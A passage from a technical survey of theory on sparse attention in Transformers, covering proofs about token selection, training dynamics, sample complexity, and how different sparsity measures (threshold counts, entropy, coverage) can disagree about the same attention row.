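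In *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning*, Oymak, Rawat and colleagues (2023) arrive at the same classifier by studying prompt-tuning, which adapts a pretrained Transformer by freezing its weights and training a few extra input vectors. They show that one such vector plays the role of $q$. In their data, a fraction $\zeta$ of each input's tokens is relevant. Each relevant token equals $q_\star + y w_\star$ without noise, where $q_\star$ marks relevance and $y = \pm 1$ is the label. To study training, they take the other tokens to be pure noise. They prove that three gradient steps put nearly all the attention weight on the relevant tokens, and that the error then falls exponentially with the squared length of $q_\star$. The error bound is also proportional to the number of tokens $L$, so the length of $q_\star$ has to grow like $\sqrt{\log L}$ to keep the bound small, as $\theta$ does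 in the other model.

Attention's gain over pooling is larger when $\zeta$ is smaller. With 10,000 tokens, noise of standard deviation 1 and $w_\star$ of length 1, the pooled classifier errs on 16% of inputs if 1% of the tokens are relevant, and on practically none if 10% are. But a small $\zeta$ also makes learning harder. The number of examples that suffices in the proof grows like $1/\zeta^4$, so going from 10% relevant tokens to 1% multiplies it by 10,000. Fewer examples may be enough, though the first gradient step in both models is weaker when relevant tokens are rarer.

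Oymak and colleagues also compare their head, whose trained query is the same for every input, with self-attention, where each token supplies its own query. When the irrelevant tokens in half of the inputs carry a reversed and sufficiently strong copy of the relevant signal, self-attention followed by pooling does no better than guessing, while their head classifies perfectly. The result favours heads with a fixed query over other forms of attention.

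### Width, memory and training examples

*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) studies a sparse averaging task. Each position holds a vector of $d$ numbers and a list of $R$ positions, and the output there is the average of the vectors at the listed positions. Unlike in the tasks so far, the input lists the relevant tokens, so the learner doesn't have to discover what marks them. The only question is how large a network must be to retrieve them.

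One attention head can average the $R$ tokens on a list to within a permitted error $\epsilon$, using query and key vectors whose dimension is of order $d + R\log L$. Each position gets a random key, and for each list some query has a dot product of 1 with the keys on the list and at most 1/2 with the others. Multiplying these scores by about $2\log(4L/\epsilon)$ gives listed tokens a lead of about $\log(4L/\epsilon)$, so softmax gives each of them a weight close to $1/R$ and the others almost none. The lead grows logarithmically with sequence length, as it does when a single token must outweigh many others with equal scores.

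A fully connected network needs at least $Ld/2$ units in its first layer if $R \le L/2$. With fewer units, some pairs of inputs with different answers produce the same first-layer values and therefore the same output. A recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and keeps a running memory, needs at least $(L-1)/2$ bits of memory even if each output is a single number copied from one position. The lists may arrive after the vectors, so the network has to store everything it might need. For $L = 10{,}000$ tokens of $d = 100$ numbers each, the bounds are 500,000 units and about 5,000 bits.

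Sanford and colleagues also give a task that one attention layer does badly, even though two other tokens are enough to prove a positive answer. Each token is a whole number, and the output at a position is 1 if the number there and two others in the sequence add up to a multiple of some $M$. For one attention layer to do this, the product of the number of heads, the vector length and the numerical precision must grow almost in proportion to $L$. If the sum involves only one other number, a single head with vectors of length 3 is enough. A head scores each token separately against one query, so it can find a partner that is recognisable by itself, but not a pair that can only be recognised together.

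*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* studies whether training finds the averaging solution when each input has one list instead of one for each position. It proves that gradient descent on the exact average risk, starting from zero, brings the weight on each listed token to $1/R$ if $R$ is at least 2 and below $L/4$. The loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps. If the positions have random codes that are redrawn throughout training, the head also works on longer sequences. In an experiment that trained on sequences of 200 tokens with three on the list, the head with redrawn codes handled 250 to 400 tokens, while one with fixed codes still had a clear error.

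The "cannot" in that title has a narrow meaning. It refers to fully connected networks with fewer than $Ld$ units in the first layer, whose average squared error is at least

$$\frac{L-R}{L\,R\,(L-1)}.$$

For 200 tokens and a list of three, the proven gap is 0.0017. With $d = 5$, as in the experiment, always predicting zero has an error of 1.67, so the gap is about a thousandth of the error that a good model removes. The bound has to cover a network only one unit too narrow, so it could hardly be large. Much narrower networks probably do far worse, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

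Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues study how many training examples a model needs. In their setup, the output can be any function of the $R$ listed tokens that a modest two-layer network can approximate, which also covers words that modify each other, as in "not good". A one-layer Transformer with $R$ heads can fetch one token with each head and then combine them, and the number of examples it needs barely depends on the sequence length $L$. With far fewer heads, it fails on some of these tasks even with unlimited data.

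A feedforward network trained in either of two common ways, with weight decay or by choosing the solution with the smallest weights, needs at least $Ld$ examples to learn from inputs of $L$ tokens with $d$ numbers each. This holds even if the network is infinitely wide and each input has only one relevant token, which all outputs share. With $n$ examples, its risk is at least $1 - n/(Ld)$, where always predicting zero has a risk of 1. For 10,000 tokens of ten numbers each, the risk after 50,000 examples is therefore at least one half. Both training methods keep the first layer's weights within the span of the training inputs. When there are fewer examples than input dimensions, the network's output cannot depend on the remaining directions, but the label may depend on any of them. The theorem does not limit what feedforward networks can represent.

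If all outputs in a sequence need the same few tokens, a recurrent network also learns from a number of examples that barely depends on $L$, but that number grows like a power of $L$ if each output needs its own set of tokens. Each output needs equally few tokens in both cases, so the separation between Transformers and recurrent networks comes from the need to make many different lookups at once.

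### Functions of few variables

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, start from the architecture instead of the task. They limit the size of a Transformer's weights and count how many noticeably different functions such networks can compute. The fewer there are, the fewer examples are needed for training error to be a reliable guide to error on new data. They prove that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. The key step again uses a property of softmax. If no score changes by more than a small amount, the head's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of that amount, however many tokens there are.

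Edelman and colleagues show that Transformers with small weights can represent functions that depend on only a few tokens, a bias they call "sparse variable creation". They also found in experiments that Transformers trained with gradient descent could learn a noisy version of the parity task in which only a few hidden positions of the string count.

The theorem does not assume that the data are sparse, and it does not apply only to sparse functions. For example, the average of all tokens depends on every one of them, yet a head can compute it with query and key weights of zero, the smallest possible. The theorem shows that functions of few tokens are easy to learn, but not that a Transformer is more likely to learn them than dense functions that are equally easy, or that language consists of them.

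### When more tokens matter, or always the same ones

All the separations shrink as more tokens become relevant. The signal strengths below are those needed for 1% error on Barnfield and colleagues' task with 10,000 tokens and equally common classes.

| Relevant tokens | Signal needed, pooled classifier | Signal needed, highest-scoring token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 465 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 47 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
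| 1,000 | 0.47 | 2.1 |

Pooling becomes the better method at around 160 relevant tokens, or 1.6% of the sequence. Attention can always imitate pooling by setting $q = 0$, so in principle it never does worse, but it has no advantage when most tokens carry the signal. Language can require more than the table reflects, because the relevant tokens here all carry the same signal and any one of them is enough.

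In sparse averaging, the width that attention needs grows almost in proportion to $R$. When the lists cover nearly half the sequence, it grows almost in proportion to $L$, as a fully connected network's does. When they cover the whole sequence, the answer is a plain average, which any of these architectures can compute, and the error floor for narrow fully connected networks is zero. In Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues' theorem, the number of examples that suffices for a Transformer grows at least as fast as $R^3$. For $R = L$ it exceeds the minimum of $Ld$ examples that a feedforward network needs, so the two bounds no longer show that the Transformer needs fewer examples. In Oymak and colleagues' model, the gradient that trains the head to select tokens is proportional to $\zeta(1-\zeta)$, so it shrinks toward zero when nearly all tokens are relevant.

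The comparisons with flattened and feedforward networks also depend on the relevant positions varying. If the one relevant token were always in the same place, the flattened classifier would reach 1% error at any length with a signal of 4.7, whereas the attention head needs 7.1 for 10,000 tokens. Pooling would do as poorly as before, because it dilutes the signal wherever the token is.

The proofs that attention can *learn* such tasks depend less on varying positions. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study a version of sparse averaging where the list of positions to average is the same for every input and isn't given to the model. They prove that gradient descent recovers the list, with a loss that falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, and find that training proceeds much as it does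 with varying lists. But an ordinary linear layer can also average a fixed set of positions, so this version of the task doesn't show an advantage for attention.

The models in Barnfield and colleagues, Oymak and colleagues, and the gradient-descent proof for sparse averaging all have a single head trained on tokens with independent noise. In language, nearby tokens are related, and this could change the comparison in either direction. For example, if all the tokens of an input shared part of their noise, averaging would not cancel that part, and a pooled classifier would need a signal proportional to $L$ instead of $\sqrt{L}$. The models also lack the earlier layers of a real Transformer, which supply the context that relevance often depends on.

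The models also don't cover how training would deal with noise from many heads that find no relevant token. The negative inputs in Barnfield and colleagues' task contain no relevant token, so the head passes on a mixture of noise. With a single head, the classifier can learn a threshold that ignores this noise. In a large Transformer, many heads may find nothing relevant for a given token, and each would add similar noise to the token's vector.

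Xu, Sagitova and colleagues lift some of these restrictions in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026). Their framework covers attention networks with several layers and heads as well as correlated tokens, and it doesn't assume that only a few tokens matter. They prove that, as $d$ grows, the average loss depends on a small set of summary quantities. For heads that use the same matrix for queries and keys, they show that training begins to pick up the right structure after on the order of $d^2\log d$ examples. They hold the sequence length fixed, so their theorems don't address how the signal, width or data that a network needs grows with length.

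## Sparse attention as a result of training

The theories in the last two sections assume data in which only a few tokens matter. Other work drops this assumption and tries to prove that training concentrates the attention weights. The meaning of such a proof depends on what the theory assumes about the correct output. If the correct output depends on only a few tokens, training has found sparsity that was already in the data. If many tokens would have served equally well and the head still attends to only a few, training has created the sparsity, and the attention map is poor evidence about the task.

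### Why a softmax head moves towards one token

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, study the same kind of head as Barnfield and colleagues, with one trainable query vector $p$ for all inputs. Each input has tokens $x_t$ with keys $k_t$ and a label $Y = \pm 1$. The weights $a_t$ are the softmax of the scores $k_t^\top p$, and a fixed vector $v$ turns the head's output into a number:

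$$f(X) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} a_t\, x_t^\top v.$$

Let $\gamma_t = Y x_t^\top v$ be the usefulness of token $t$, meaning how far it would push the prediction towards the right label if it had all the weight. Then $Y f(X) = \sum_t a_t \gamma_t$ is a weighted average of the usefulness values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The loss falls as $Y f(X)$ rises, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the most useful token, however small that token's advantage. With two tokens of usefulness 1 and 0.9, equal weights give a logistic loss of 0.327 and full weight on the first gives 0.313. Training therefore favours the first token, even though either token alone, or their average, would classify the input correctly.

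Softmax can't give a token a weight of exactly 1, so $p$ keeps getting longer. When $p$ is long, another token's weight is about $e^{-p^\top(k_{\text{best}} - k_t)}$, and most of the remaining loss comes from the token with the smallest gap. For a given length, the best direction therefore makes the smallest gap as large as possible. This is the problem that a support vector machine solves:

$$\min_p \|p\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p^\top (k_{i,\text{best}} - k_{i,t}) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every input } i \text{ and every other token } t.$$

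Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that if each input has a single most useful token, the best $p$ of length at most $R$ turns towards this max-margin direction as $R$ grows. They prove that gradient descent converges to it from any starting point only for a single training input whose other tokens are all equally useful. With more inputs, gradient descent can converge to a direction that selects "locally optimal" tokens, provided $p$ starts long enough and close enough to that direction. A locally optimal token only has to be more useful than the tokens with the smallest gap to it, so the head may select a token that isn't the most useful.

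These theorems do not assume a sparse signal in the data. Suppose that every token carries the label plus independent noise, so that averaging all the tokens gives the best predictions on new inputs. If the keys of $n$ training inputs are in general position and have at least $n(L-1)$ dimensions, then for any choice of one token per input, some $p$ selects those tokens. The best $p$ then turns towards selecting the token in each input whose noise happens to agree most with the label. The resulting attention map is as sparse as possible, although every token was equally relevant.

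However, the argument depends on $v$ staying fixed. When $v$ trains too, Tarzanagh and colleagues assume that selecting one token per input separates the classes by the widest margin and that mixing in other tokens strictly narrows that margin. This makes a sparse target a premise again. The theorems also describe a limit of unbounded length, and the average score spread of 5.7 in Gemma 2B suggests that trained models stop well short of it.

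Tarzanagh and colleagues illustrated the theory in 2023 by training a vision Transformer from scratch on the small labelled images of CIFAR-10. They averaged the CLS token's attention over the 12 heads and measured sparsity by $1/\sum_t a_t^2$, which is 256 when the weights are uniform over the 256 image patches and 1 when one patch has all the weight. During 400 passes through the data, this measure fell while the query and key weights grew, as the theory predicts. But the experiment doesn't show whether the network was finding the patches that determined the label or concentrating its attention for the reason in the two-token example.

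### How attention learns to find a relevant token

The max-margin theorems describe where training ends, but not how long it takes or how the attention weights and the value matrix learn together. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, answer both questions in a small model. Each input has $L$ random tokens of dimension $d$, with entries of variance $1/d$, and the target is $W^* x_L$, a linear function of the last token. This is single-location regression with the relevant token always in the same place. The model predicts

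$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{L} a_t x_t,$$

where the scores behind the weights $a_t$ are themselves the trainable parameters, so the head can't use the tokens' content.

Training starts from $W = 0$ and equal scores. Zucchet and colleagues show that two numbers then describe it. One is $w$, the distance that $W$ has moved in the direction of $W^*$, which should end at $\sqrt d$. The other is $g$, the last token's lead in score over the rest, which gives it the weight $a = 1/(1 + (L-1)e^{-g})$. For gradient descent with very small steps on the exact average error, the two numbers change at the rates

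$$\dot w = \frac{a(\sqrt d - a w)}{d} - \frac{(1-a)^2 w}{d(L-1)},$$

$$\dot g = a(1-a)\left(\frac{w(\sqrt d - a w)}{d} + \frac{(1-a) w^2}{d(L-1)}\right).$$

Every term in the second equation contains $w$, so the lead cannot grow while $w$ is zero. The model then outputs zero whatever it attends to. The weight $w$ has to grow first, and it grows slowly, at a rate of $1/(L\sqrt d)$, because attention is uniform at first and gives the relevant token only $1/L$ of the total. Once $w$ is positive, the lead grows too, and each speeds up the other's growth. Barnfield and colleagues' two gradient steps follow the same order, with the classifier's direction first and the query second.

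The length of the initial plateau follows from the two equations. While $a$ is small, it is about $e^g/L$, and dropping the minor terms leaves

$$\dot w \approx \frac{e^g}{L\sqrt d}, \qquad \dot g \approx \frac{w\, e^g}{L\sqrt d}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives $g = w^2/2$, so the plateau lasts about

$$L\sqrt d \int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\, dw = \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; L\sqrt d \approx 1.25\, L\sqrt d.$$

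Zucchet and colleagues instead linearize the equations around the starting point and estimate that the error falls by a fraction $\varepsilon$ after a time $\tfrac12 L\sqrt d\,\ln(2\varepsilon L\sqrt d)$. The logarithm comes from extending the linear equations beyond the point where they are accurate. In their simulations of the model, the plateau lasted $1.51\, L^{0.99} d^{0.49}$, which is nearly proportional to $L\sqrt d$, with no logarithm.

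The table follows the two equations for 512 tokens of dimension 64, where $w$ should end at 8. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Time | $w$ | Lead $g$ | Weight on the relevant token | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 100% |
| 3,600 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.6% | 99% |
| 5,200 | 3 | 4.6 | 17% | 88% |
| 5,300 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 87% | 20% |

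For more than nine tenths of the time the error hardly moves, and then most of it disappears in about 100 units.

If the relevant token appears $B$ times in each input, always in the same positions, uniform attention already gives its copies $B/L$ of the weight, and the plateau shortens to about $1.25\,L\sqrt d/B$. Eight copies reduce the 5,300 units in the table to roughly 660. Repetition makes the target less sparse, so this model learns sparser targets more slowly. Repeating one particular token across inputs also shortens the plateau. If the relevant token is a fixed vector in a quarter of the inputs, the plateau in the example is about 2.1 times shorter, although learning is slower in the long run.

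Zucchet and colleagues then trained a two-layer Transformer with four heads, using the Adam optimiser. They placed the relevant token at random and marked it with an extra input feature. The error again stayed flat and then dropped, but the plateau now lasted

$$0.76\, d^{1.29}\, L^{0.80}\, B^{-0.80}$$

steps. Doubling the length multiplies this by 1.7 instead of 2, doubling the dimension by 2.4 instead of 1.4, and eight copies shorten it 5.3 times instead of 8. Much of the change in the length exponent comes from the optimiser. A one-layer, one-head Transformer had a length exponent of 0.57 with Adam and 1.07 with plain gradient descent. The dimension exponent was far above one half with both.

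The target in this task was built to depend on one token, and training finds that sparsity. Zucchet and colleagues argue that their second task is different because nothing in it forces the attention maps to be sparse. The input is a list of letter pairs followed by one of the letters, and the model must output that letter's partner. The maps still became concentrated, and doubling the number of pairs made the plateau about 4.8 times longer. They suggest that the number of pairs matters so much because two attention layers have to learn their patterns together. The architecture is free to attend broadly, but the answer still depends on only the final letter and one pair.

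### Sparse patterns learned in stages or all at once

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers*, prove that attention concentrates during training in a network with one attention layer and a two-layer perceptron. Their tokens are noisy copies of a few fixed patterns, and two of the patterns decide the label by majority vote. The total attention weight on tokens with the winning pattern approaches nearly 1, with a gap that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training steps. If those tokens make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the input, about $1/\alpha^2$ examples are enough, up to constants, compared with $1/\alpha^4$ if the query and key matrices stay fixed. The proof assumes the initial model already maps different patterns to nearly perpendicular vectors.

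Here too, the irrelevant tokens are irrelevant by design. The resulting sparsity is also weak. In Li and colleagues' test of the attention map, 25 of the 50 tokens had the winning pattern. Once those 25 hold all the weight, each has about 4%, only twice its share under uniform attention.

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained a one-layer Transformer with three heads on a task where the next token depends on the previous 12. Those tokens form three groups of four, and the nearest group has the strongest influence. After 60 steps, all three heads attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. Yüksel and colleagues call the first phase competitive and the later one cooperative, because in the later phase the remaining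 heads adjust their values to offset errors that the departing head introduces.

In a simplified regression version, identical heads provably all converge to the most influential position. Heads that start slightly different stay close to that path for longer when their initial differences are smaller. In the experiments, heads that started identical never separated, and the model learned only one pattern.

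The data determine which groups of tokens are relevant but, unlike in single-location tasks, not how the heads attend to them. Suppose two past tokens matter, through matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$. Each head can attend to one of them, or both heads can attend to both tokens, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 in one head and 1/3 and 2/3 in the other, and with value matrices $2A_1 - A_2$ and $2A_2 - A_1$. The predictions are identical, but training consistently produced the sparse, separate patterns. The preference for one group per head therefore comes from training, although tokens further back are irrelevant because of the data.

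Attention can also focus on fewer tokens than the task depends on. With only 600 training examples, the model concentrated on the two most influential groups and gave the third very little weight. All three affect the next token, so the attention map understates the number of relevant tokens.

Zucchet and colleagues' transition happens over training time. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, study how attention changes with the amount of training data. Their one-layer network must output the previous token at each position. They calculate the probability of each attention pattern given the data, and show that two numbers describe the likely patterns, one for how uniform the attention is and one for how strongly it copies the previous token.

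For softmax, uniform attention and copying are separate minima of the resulting landscape. As the data increase, the copying minimum deepens until it is the lower of the two, and the most probable pattern jumps from uniform attention to copying. In the experiments, this happened at about 300 training sequences, and the error fell abruptly. With linear attention, the network already attended uniformly by 100 sequences, and the copying pattern then sharpened gradually. For a fixed vocabulary, the theory predicts that the softmax jump occurs at on the order of $L\ln^2 L$ sequences and that linear attention starts to copy at on the order of $L^{3/2}$.

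Lavie and colleagues argue that observable quantities give no advance sign of the softmax transition, which would make the onset of copying intrinsically hard to predict. Because the correct pattern is copying from a single position, their theory explains why a sparse pattern appears suddenly, but not why the pattern should be sparse. The same holds for Xu and colleagues' "sparse contextual dependency process", an example of next-token prediction in which the next token is a sum over past tokens that pass a random relevance test.

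### Concentration without a sparse target

The evidence that training itself produces sparsity is stronger when the task gives no reason to prefer one token. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) shows that training through softmax generally tends to push the outputs towards concentrated distributions. Attention sinks can emerge even in a setting where every position has to produce the same target vector, which a head could do with almost any attention weights because its values can adapt to them.

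A calculation with two tokens shows how this can happen. Let a head output $a_1 c_1 + a_2 c_2$, where the weights come from softmax, and let the target be a number $b$. The values $c_1$ and $c_2$ start at zero, and the first token starts with a weight of 0.51. Setting $c_1 = c_2 = b$ gives zero error for any weights, so neither token is more relevant. But the first token's value gets a slightly larger gradient, so it grows faster, and a larger value in turn attracts more weight. If the scores and values train at the same rate, the first token's final weight depends on the size of the target:

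| Target $b$ | Final weight of the first token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.515 |
| 6.3 | 0.90 |
| 14 | 0.99 |

This is the same feedback as in Zucchet and colleagues' equations, but here it amplifies a chance difference at initialization rather than a real difference between the tokens. The concentration comes entirely from training. When the target is small, the process stops early because the error that drives it reaches zero before the weights have moved far.

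Together with the fixed-$v$ theorems of Tarzanagh and colleagues, this is the best support for deriving sparsity from training instead of assuming it. It also weakens the case for the sparse-token assumption, because if softmax and gradient descent can concentrate attention even when no token is special, a theorist can't infer from a concentrated attention map that the task has few relevant tokens.

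### Sparse grammars

Language might also be sparse in a sense mostly unrelated to how many tokens matter. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, train Transformers on four-token sequences from random grammars. A root symbol expands into two hidden symbols, and each of these expands into two tokens. All symbols come from a vocabulary of size $V$. The effective number of expansions per symbol grows as a power of $V$ in a dense grammar, but stays small in a sparse one, however large $V$ is.

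A two-layer Transformer learned to predict the last of four tokens from the other three. On dense grammars, it first learned to use the neighbouring token, which shares a hidden parent with the last one, after a number of steps proportional to the vocabulary size $V$. It used the first two tokens as well only after a number of steps proportional to $V^3$. On sparse grammars, it learned everything in one stage, in a number of steps roughly proportional to $\sqrt V$. Doubling the vocabulary therefore makes full learning about 8 times slower on a dense grammar and 1.4 times slower on a sparse one. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta derive the exponents 1 and 1/2 for a simple linear model trained with Adam, but they do not derive the exponent 3.

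Sparsity in these grammars limits how many combinations of symbols occur, and it changes the order and speed of learning. It does not reduce the number of relevant tokens. The first two tokens help predict the last one in both kinds of grammar, and they add more in the sparse grammar, relative to what the neighbour provides.

The dense case also shows that a network can depend on few tokens because its training is unfinished. With a vocabulary of 48, the model predicted the last token from its neighbour alone over a roughly thousandfold range of training time, although the other two tokens also carried information. A theorist who examined the model during that period could wrongly conclude that one token determines the answer.

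The one-layer theories leave out depth, which may matter for these grammars. In preliminary experiments at the boundary between the two regimes, a one-layer Transformer stalled above the lowest possible error, while a two-layer one reached it. On a very sparse grammar, one layer did as well as two. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta did not measure attention maps, so it is still unknown whether sparse rules also produce concentrated attention.

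## Why a sparse-looking map may not mean that few tokens matter

Whether a head's attention counts as concentrated depends on the measure, since the same row can be extremely sparse by one common measure and nearly flat by another. Yang and Li begin their sceptical argument with this problem, then examine how dropping the small weights affects the head's output.

### Measuring a row

The simplest measure counts the attention weights above a threshold, and a row has count sparsity if few weights exceed it. Since the weights sum to 1, at most 99 of them can exceed a threshold of 0.01. In a row of 8,192 tokens, at least 8,093 weights (98.8%) are therefore at or below 0.01, whatever the head has learned. Even a head that gives every token the same weight, about 0.00012, counts as 100% sparse. The percentage also changes with sequence length, even when attention stays uniform, from 0% sparse over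 50 tokens to 100% sparse over 200.

Yang and Li avoid this artefact by counting the weights above a tenth of the largest one, so a uniform row counts as fully dense. But this count ignores the total weight of the small entries. If one token in a row of 10,000 has a pre-softmax score 5 higher than the others, which are all tied, it is the only token counted, yet it has just 1.5% of the weight.

Coverage sparsity is about that total. It depends on how many of the highest-weighted tokens it takes to reach a given share of the weight, such as 90%. With the weights sorted from largest to smallest, the number needed when a share $\eta$ may be left out is

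$$K_\eta = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{(j)} \ge 1-\eta\Big\}.$$

A third measure is the entropy, $H = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j$. Its exponential $e^H$ works as an effective number of tokens, because it equals $m$ when $m$ tokens share the weight equally. The table gives the measures for four rows of 8,192 tokens.

| Row | Weights above 0.01 | $e^H$ | Tokens for 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
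| All tokens have equal weight | 0 | 8,192 | 7,373 |
| One token has half, the rest share the other half | 1 | 181 | 6,554 |
| 181 tokens share everything equally | 0 | 181 | 163 |
| 50 tokens share everything equally | 50 | 50 | 45 |

The last row is the most concentrated of the four but the *least* sparse by the 0.01 threshold. The two middle rows have the same entropy, but one needs 40 times as many tokens as the other to reach 90%. Tarzanagh and colleagues used $1/\sum_j a_j^2$ on their vision Transformer, and this measure is about 4 for the second row because squaring makes the one large weight dominate.

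Coverage is the most informative of these numbers for dropping tokens, but it doesn't identify the tokens, which may differ from query to query. *Partition the Support, Reconstruct the Residual* (Taghavi, Langari and Pandey, 2026) reports how much they differ in video generation models. In Wan2.2, the median query needed 6.2% of the tokens for 90% of its attention weight, while groups of eight queries with similar content needed 22.9% between them. In Cosmos-Predict2.5, the figures were 56.5% and 77.7%. Each row of an attention map can therefore be fairly sparse while the head as a whole uses much of the input.

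### How fast the scores must fall

If a row's scores are sorted from highest to lowest, and $G(j)$ is the gap between the highest score and the $j$-th, then the $j$-th weight is $e^{-G(j)}$ times the largest, so the gaps alone determine the coverage. Yang and Li compare the gaps with the logarithm of the rank $j$. If $G(j) = \gamma \log j$, the weights fall like $1/j^\gamma$, and the sum $1 + 1/2^\gamma + 1/3^\gamma + \dots$ stays bounded as the row gets longer only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1.

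Their theorem turns this into a budget. If $G(j) \ge \gamma\log j - b$ at every rank, with $\gamma > 1$ and some constant $b \ge 0$, then $K_\eta$ is at most $M$, rounded up to a whole number, where

$$M^{\gamma-1} = \frac{e^b}{\eta\,(\gamma-1)}.$$

This limit doesn't depend on the length $L$. If instead $G(j) \le \gamma\log j + b$ at every rank $j$, with $\gamma < 1$, at least $\tfrac12(1-\eta)e^{-b}L^{1-\gamma}$ tokens are needed, so no fixed number is enough for long inputs.

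A slope of 1 means that the score drops by 2.3 points with every tenfold increase in rank. The next table gives the numbers for rows whose gap is exactly $\gamma\log j$.

| Slope $\gamma$ | Weights above a tenth of the largest | Tokens for 90%, $L$ = 10,000 | Tokens for 90%, $L$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 51 | 58 |
| 1 | 9 | about 3,800 | about 237,000 |
| 0.5 | 99 | about 8,100 | about 810,000 |

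With a slope of 1, nine tokens stand out however long the row is, but in a million-token row it takes nearly a quarter of the tokens to make up 90% of the weight. Rows with slopes of 1 and 1.5 would look much alike on a plot.

The theorem doesn't settle the case where the slope is exactly 1, because the outcome then depends on smaller terms in the gaps. It also requires the condition to hold at every rank, so a slope fitted to the first 4,000 tokens doesn't guarantee anything about the next 100,000. Yang and Li found that a fit at 4,000 tokens mispredicted the coverage of trained models at 128,000 tokens by a factor of more than 1.5.

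The spread between a row's highest and lowest scores also limits how much of the attention weight a few tokens can hold. In Gemma 2B, this spread averages 5.7 on a text of about 4,000 tokens. In a row with that spread, every token gets at least $e^{-5.7}$, or 0.3%, of the largest weight. Even in the most concentrated case, where some tokens tie at the top and all the others tie at the bottom, covering 90% of the weight takes about 117 tokens. That is only 3% of the row, so a picture of it could look very sparse even though many tokens share most of the weight.

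### Normally distributed scores

A simple random model separates the two measures most clearly. Suppose the scores in a row are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Yang and Li prove that, at a threshold falling roughly like $1/L$, the number of large weights grows only like $\log L$. Yet the share of tokens needed for coverage approaches a constant,

$$\frac{K_\eta}{L} \to \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\eta) - \sigma\big),$$

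where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 1$ and 90% of the weight, the constant is 0.61.

With 10,000 tokens and $\sigma = 1$, about nine weights exceed 0.0014, which is 14 times the average. Together, those nine tokens hold about 1.7% of the total weight, and reaching 90% takes about 6,100 tokens. Softmax's exponential favours high scores, but very high scores are rare, so the weight is distributed across scores like a normal distribution centred at $\sigma^2$ instead of 0. When $\sigma = 1$, most of the weight is therefore on tokens that score about one standard deviation above average, and there are thousands of those.

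The constant falls from 24% for $\sigma = 2$ to 4.3% for $\sigma = 3$. For 10,000 tokens, that is still about 430 tokens, and the number grows in proportion to the sequence length.

*Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the same assumption of independent normal scores but reaches the opposite conclusion, that softmax leads to a "winner-takes-most" outcome because the highest of many scores lies far above a typical one. The highest score does exceed the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log L}$, but the top token's share of the attention shrinks as the row gets longer, because $e^{\sigma\sqrt{2\log L}}$ grows more slowly than $L$. With 10,000 tokens and $\sigma = 1$, the gap is about 4.3 points, so the top token has about 73 times the weight of an average-scoring token but under half a percent of the total.

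*How Sparse Attention Approximates Exact Attention?* (Deng, Song and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that attention is "naturally sparse". Its first version assumes that the inputs are normally distributed after layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, and derives from this that the attention scores are normally distributed too. It calls a row of attention weights sparse if all but $k$ of them are at most some small $\epsilon$, and shows that this holds with high probability for suitable $\epsilon$. Larger query and key weights make the scores vary more and the rows sparser.

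This is count sparsity. Under the accompanying error bound, dropping $L-k$ tokens, each with a weight of at most $\epsilon$, changes the output by at most $(L-k)\epsilon$ times the largest value. To guarantee an error of at most 10% of that value with 10,000 tokens and 100 kept, $\epsilon$ would have to be about 0.00001, a tenth of the average weight. With normally distributed scores and $\sigma = 1$, about 96% of the weights are larger than that, so the bound doesn't guarantee that accuracy.

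Deng and colleagues also tested an algorithm based on this analysis in ChatGLM2-6B, an open language model, on texts of more than 8,000 tokens. The average score over six kinds of task was 95.3 with exact attention, 84.6 when the algorithm replaced exact attention in seven layers, and 64.2 when it did so in 28. Some of the decline may come from the algorithm failing to find the largest weights, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of dropping small ones.

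The 2025 revision assumes independent, bounded inputs and reaches a more careful conclusion. About $L^C$ of the $L$ tokens are enough to approximate the attention matrix, for some constant $C$ between 0 and 1, while $\log L$ tokens or fewer leave an error that doesn't vanish. If $C$ were one half, 100 tokens out of 10,000 would be enough, or 1,000 out of a million. So even under this result, no fixed number of tokens is enough as the input gets longer, although the share needed shrinks.

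Yang and Li, one of whom also worked on the earlier paper, treat its count as their "starting point, not a compression guarantee", because it doesn't determine how much weight the selected tokens hold. An approximation's error in each entry can shrink even though it loses most of the weight. For example, replacing a uniform row of length $L$ with zeros removes all the weight, but the error in each entry is only $1/L$, which vanishes as $L$ grows.

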